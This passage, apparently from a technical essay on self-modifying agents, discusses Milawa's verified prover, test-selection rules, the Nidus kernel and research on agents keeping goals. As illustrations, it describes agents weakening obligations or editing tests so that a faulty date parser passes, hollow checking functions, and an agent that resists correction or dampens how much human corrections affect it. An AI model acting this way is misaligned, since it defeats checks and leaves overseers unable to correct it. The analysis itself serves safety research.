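Davis and Myreen closed such gaps for Milawa. Using HOL4, they proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that its 1,700-line kernel follows the logic, and that a purpose-built Lisp system called Jitawa runs the kernel correctly. Jitawa has 8,200 lines of verified machine code for x86 processors. Together, these proofs show that Milawa can never prove a false statement when it runs on Jitawa, whatever checkers its users switch to. The trusted base still includes HOL4, the processor, the model of the processor, and 200 lines of unverified C code that set aside memory.

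### Agreement with the old standard

Löb's theorem doesn't stand in Milawa's way because the fidelity claim says nothing about truth. The parent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's argument needed

$$\Box\varphi \Rightarrow \varphi,$$

which leads from "$T$ proves it" to "it is true". Davis needed only

$$\Box_{new}\,\varphi \Rightarrow \Box_{level1}\,\varphi,$$

which leads from one kind of proof to another. This is a statement about which strings of symbols two programs accept, and a theory can prove such things about itself. In the simplest case, the new checker is an exact copy of the old one. The fidelity claim is then trivial, but the theory still can't prove that everything the copy accepts is true.

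If Level 1 had a false axiom, Level 11 would have inherited its consequences, and every fidelity proof would still have been valid. Confidence that Milawa's theorems are true therefore has to come from outside those proofs. In 2009 it came from people reading the logic and the Level 1 checker. Davis thought that having a prover vouch for itself would be like asking someone whether they ever lie. Davis and Myreen later proved that the theorems are true, but they used HOL4, whose logic is stronger than Milawa's, just as the parent that reasons in $T_{10}$ approves a successor that reasons in the weaker $T_9$.

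Milawa works because its designer accepted a weaker condition for replacing a checker, so it doesn't overcome the obstacle. An agent could use the same condition. Suppose an agent that acts only on Level 1 proofs of safety is to hand over to a successor that acts on Level 11 proofs. It can prove that the successor will take only actions that its own rule would have allowed given enough time to search. If its designers have decided this is sufficient, it can hand over, and its successors can do the same indefinitely without running out of levels. But no successor will be able to prove anything the original theory couldn't.

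#### Faster rules and looser rules

The distinction also applies to acceptance rules that don't involve proofs. Suppose the billing company's tests now take three hours, and an agent proposes a new rule that runs only the tests that depend on the changed code. The agreement statement is that the old rule would have accepted every change the new rule accepts. The agent can establish this if the incumbent passes every test, the record of dependencies is complete, and tests always give the same result on the same code, because every skipped test would then pass again.

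A rule that requires only 95% of tests to pass fails this condition because, with the original tests, it would accept the agent's date parser, which the old rule rejects. Progent similarly defines a stricter policy as one that allows only calls the old policy allowed.

As with Milawa, a new rule that agrees with the old one also repeats its mistakes. If someone had already changed the 30 February test to expect 2 March, the faster rule would keep accepting parsers that return 2 March.

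Sometimes a new rule is meant to accept more than the old one, because the old one rejects good changes. The two rules then can't agree, so the evidence has to show that the new rule still protects what the old one was meant to protect. Each time Axon's repair agent loosened the compiler's certificate checker, it proved the checker's correctness theorem again. It wrote those proofs in Lean, so they did not rely on the checker itself. For most acceptance rules, nobody has stated the purpose precisely enough to prove anything about it, so a person has to judge the looser rule.

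### Nidus: rules that apply to changes in the rules

*Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026) describes a system in which the rules for accepting changes also govern changes to those rules. Nidus manages software projects in which AI agents do most of the work. It keeps a project's requirements, design, records of evidence and proof obligations in a single structured file. An obligation here is a rule that a program can check, such as "every requirement has a link to the component that fulfils it". A kernel tests each proposed edit against all the obligations and saves the edit only if it passes. Agents based on Claude, Gemini and Codex used Nidus to build Nidus itself, a 100,000-line system.

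In one example, an agent tries to mark a feature as delivered without listing any tests for it. The project's own obligations allow this, but the project has also imported rules from the wider organisation, and one of them requires tests for every delivered feature. The kernel therefore rejects the edit.

The obligations are part of the same file, so an edit to an obligation goes through the same check. Gorinevski calls this recursive self-governance. People can also mark an obligation as immutable, and the kernel then rejects any edit that removes or weakens it. If $S_i$ is the file after $i$ accepted edits and $\Pi_i$ is the set of obligations it then contains, Gorinevski proves that

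$$S_i \text{ satisfies } \Pi_i \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad \Pi_0^{imm} \subseteq \Pi_n,$$

where $\Pi_0^{imm}$ contains the obligations that were immutable at the start.

The first part is weaker than it may seem, because each version has to satisfy only the obligations in force at the time. Suppose an ordinary obligation requires the date parser to reject impossible dates. An agent proposes to replace that obligation with one that requires the parser to return either a date or an error. The current parser satisfies both. The number of obligations stays the same, so the edit complies with Nidus's rule that this number must never fall. Unless some other obligation forbids the edit, the kernel accepts it. The agent then proposes its faulty parser, which the kernel also accepts. The theorem still holds, because every version satisfied its own obligations.

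Marking the original obligation as immutable would have stopped the first edit. The protection in this example therefore comes from a fixed rule, and applying the rules to themselves adds little. Passing the old rules shows that an edit broke none of them at the time. Milawa's fidelity claim covers everything the new checker will ever accept, but Nidus makes no comparable check on new obligations. For obligations written as logical formulas, Nidus could use its solver to search for a project that the new rules accept and the old ones reject.

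The text of the obligations is also only part of the rule. Each obligation names a function that does the checking, and imported modules can supply new checking functions. When the kernel loads a module, it checks that each function takes the right input and returns either nothing, which counts as a pass, or a list of violations. A function that always returned nothing would meet that requirement, so an obligation could stay in the file word for word and no longer prohibit anything. Gorinevski does say that the guarantee depends on trusted checking functions and that mistakes in the obligations themselves can get through.

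The kernel will also protect a mistaken obligation if someone makes it immutable, and only someone who can bypass the kernel will be able to correct it.

### When an agent would keep its own goals

In Milawa and Nidus, a fixed program enforces the conditions for a change. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked whether an agent that was free to change itself in any way would choose to keep its goals. At each step, the agent in their model chooses an action in the world and either the policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) or the utility function that it will use from then on.

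"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" (Everitt et al., 2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent meets two conditions when it compares its options. It must anticipate how a modification would change its later behaviour, and it must judge the resulting future by its current utility function, not the modified one.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for winning. A bug lets it enter a command that sets its utility function to a constant 1. Suppose the agent now earns an average reward of 0.6 per game and would earn only 0.1 after the change, because it would no longer try to win.

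| How the agent judges the change | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| By the new utility function | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| By the current function, assuming it would play as before | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| By the current function, expecting to stop trying | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The first agent makes the change, the second sees no difference and might make it by accident, and only the third has a reason to refuse. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for the third kind of agent is essentially non-modifying. Such an agent may still rewrite itself to run faster, as long as its behavior stays the same. The Gödel machine is designed to be this kind of agent, since its target theorem uses the same $u$ to value both options and counts their effects over the machine's whole life.

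The theorem assumes that the agent plans perfectly and that modifying itself doesn't affect its beliefs. It also leaves out agents that tamper with the information they receive, which a companion paper covers. No coding agent meets these assumptions, so the theorem doesn't predict what such agents will do.

It is more useful as a guide to writing acceptance rules, which can contain the same two mistakes. The billing company's rule judged the new date parser by the tests the agent had just edited, which is the first agent's mistake. A more careful company might run every change against the old tests but still install the edited ones, and so make the second agent's mistake. The agent could submit the edited test with the old parser, which passes the old tests, and submit the new parser a day later, when it would be judged by the edited tests. To avoid both mistakes, the company would have to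 judge what the edited tests will let through in future by the requirements it has now.

#### Keeping goals and accepting corrections

Like Milawa's fidelity claim, Everitt and colleagues' condition preserves a standard without showing that it is a good one. If designers gave the chess agent a slightly wrong utility function and the agent met the condition, it would keep that function. It would also have a reason to stop the designers from correcting the function, because the correction would make the future worse as measured by the current one.

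Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that a self-modifying system should preserve its ability to learn from correction. Tests of its present behaviour don't show that it has done so. In their simplest example, a system learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and repeatedly edits its own learning rule so that each correction has less effect than the one before. Its work remains good, and it may still pass every behavioural test.

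One proposal is to test how strongly a system responds to a batch of corrections. An acceptance rule could apply this test by giving the incumbent and the candidate the same corrections and comparing how much each one's behaviour changes, including on tasks the corrections didn't mention. The evidence so far is a small study on synthetic data, in which a system's visible competence hardly changed while its response to corrections weakened.
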